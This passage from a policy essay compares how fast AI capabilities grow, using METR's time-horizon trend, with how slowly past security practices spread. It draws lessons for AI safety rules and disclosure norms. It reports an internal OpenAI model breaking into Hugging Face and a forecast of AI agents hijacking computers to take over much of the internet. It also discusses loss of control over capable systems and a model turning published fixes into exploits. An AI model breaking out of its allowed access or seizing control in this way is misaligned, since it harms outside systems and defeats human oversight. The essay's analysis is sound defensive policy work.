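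Rules that apply only at release would miss AI models that never leave the developer. Chrome can exempt private sites from its HTTP warning because an attacker usually has to be on the local network. But an AI model used only inside a company can still reach the outside world, as OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models internal.

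### AI changes faster than the old practices spread

METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The table compares that pace with some of the delays in the history of security practices.

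| Earlier change | Time it took | Doublings in that time, at 3.6 months each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-year certificates, from first vote to Apple's limit | About 3.5 years | 12 |
| Transparency reports, from Google's first to about thirty companies | About 4 years | 13 |
| Default phone encryption, from Apple's announcement to all new Android phones | About 5 years | 17 |
| Messenger's end-to-end encryption, from option to default | About 7 years | 23 |

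The last column is not a forecast, because the trend may not continue that long. The measure also has weaknesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% but the task lengths were much less certain.

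Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure was growing much more slowly than the trend predicted.

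These are good reasons not to assume that everything AI does improves at a rate that doubles every 3.6 months. But even at half that pace, AI capabilities would double eight times in the five years that default encryption took to reach all new Android phones. A safety rule written for one generation of models could be badly out of date before most developers adopted it.

Legislation has the same problem. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something extremely powerful in the years it can take Congress to act. The first AI safety laws came about two years after the first safety framework. That was quick by the standards of the security record, but two years would still be nearly seven doublings at METR's current rate.

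### Some accidents may leave no chance to learn

Technology companies often improved their security after something went wrong. Some of the damage was permanent, as when eavesdroppers read Iranian emails after the DigiNotar breach. But the web kept working, and browser makers and certificate authorities had time to build better protections.

Askell and colleagues warn that waiting for a released system to fail is dangerous when the failure could be catastrophic and irreversible. If an AI system helped cause a pandemic, rules made afterwards would not help the people who had died. If people permanently lost control of a very capable system, they might not be able to impose new rules at all.

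Smaller accidents may give enough warning of larger ones. Amodei treats the Hugging Face break-in as one of these smaller accidents, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet by hijacking huge numbers of computers. That forecast is very uncertain, but it is why he wants every developer to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

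Technology companies have responded to some security near misses but not others. They set up a shared fund within weeks of Heartbleed, but did nothing similar after an engineer caught the XZ back door before it did much harm. OpenAI did tighten its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. A near miss can therefore change at least the company involved, but one may not come before a much worse accident.

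### What carries over

Cheap shared tools are the most promising thing to borrow. Askell and colleagues recommend that developers work together on safety research, common benchmarks and datasets, within the limits of antitrust law. A developer with a small safety team could then run a ready-made test for dangerous abilities, much as the bakery could get a free certificate without understanding cryptography. A free test would give developers one less excuse for not testing, though delaying a model that failed would still be costly.

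Checkable rules should also work for frontier AI if they cover what a developer does. For example, a rule could require a developer to give a named outside group three weeks with each new model before release and to publish the group's findings in full. Outsiders could then spot a missing report or a late start, whereas a rule like "make the model safe" is too vague to enforce.

Norms for disclosing flaws need more adjustment. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it for everyone at once, which is easier than getting a fix to every phone, but copies that people have downloaded may never get the update. Publishing a fix has also become riskier for ordinary software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which an AI model, GLM 5.3, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Reporting flaws privately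 first still makes sense, but a fixed 30-day wait before publishing details gives less protection if attackers can work out those details from the fix.

Safety practices could still spread faster among AI developers than HTTPS did among websites. Millions of site owners had to adopt HTTPS themselves or through a hosting company, while perhaps ten developers matter most at the frontier. Governments are also involved much earlier. Amodei writes that a White House accord has called for steps similar to the outside evaluation he describes, and that the United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

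There are so few frontier developers that a government could write one rule and check that each of them follows it. It would have to act quickly, though, because within months of a model's release, more developers are able to build a comparable one.
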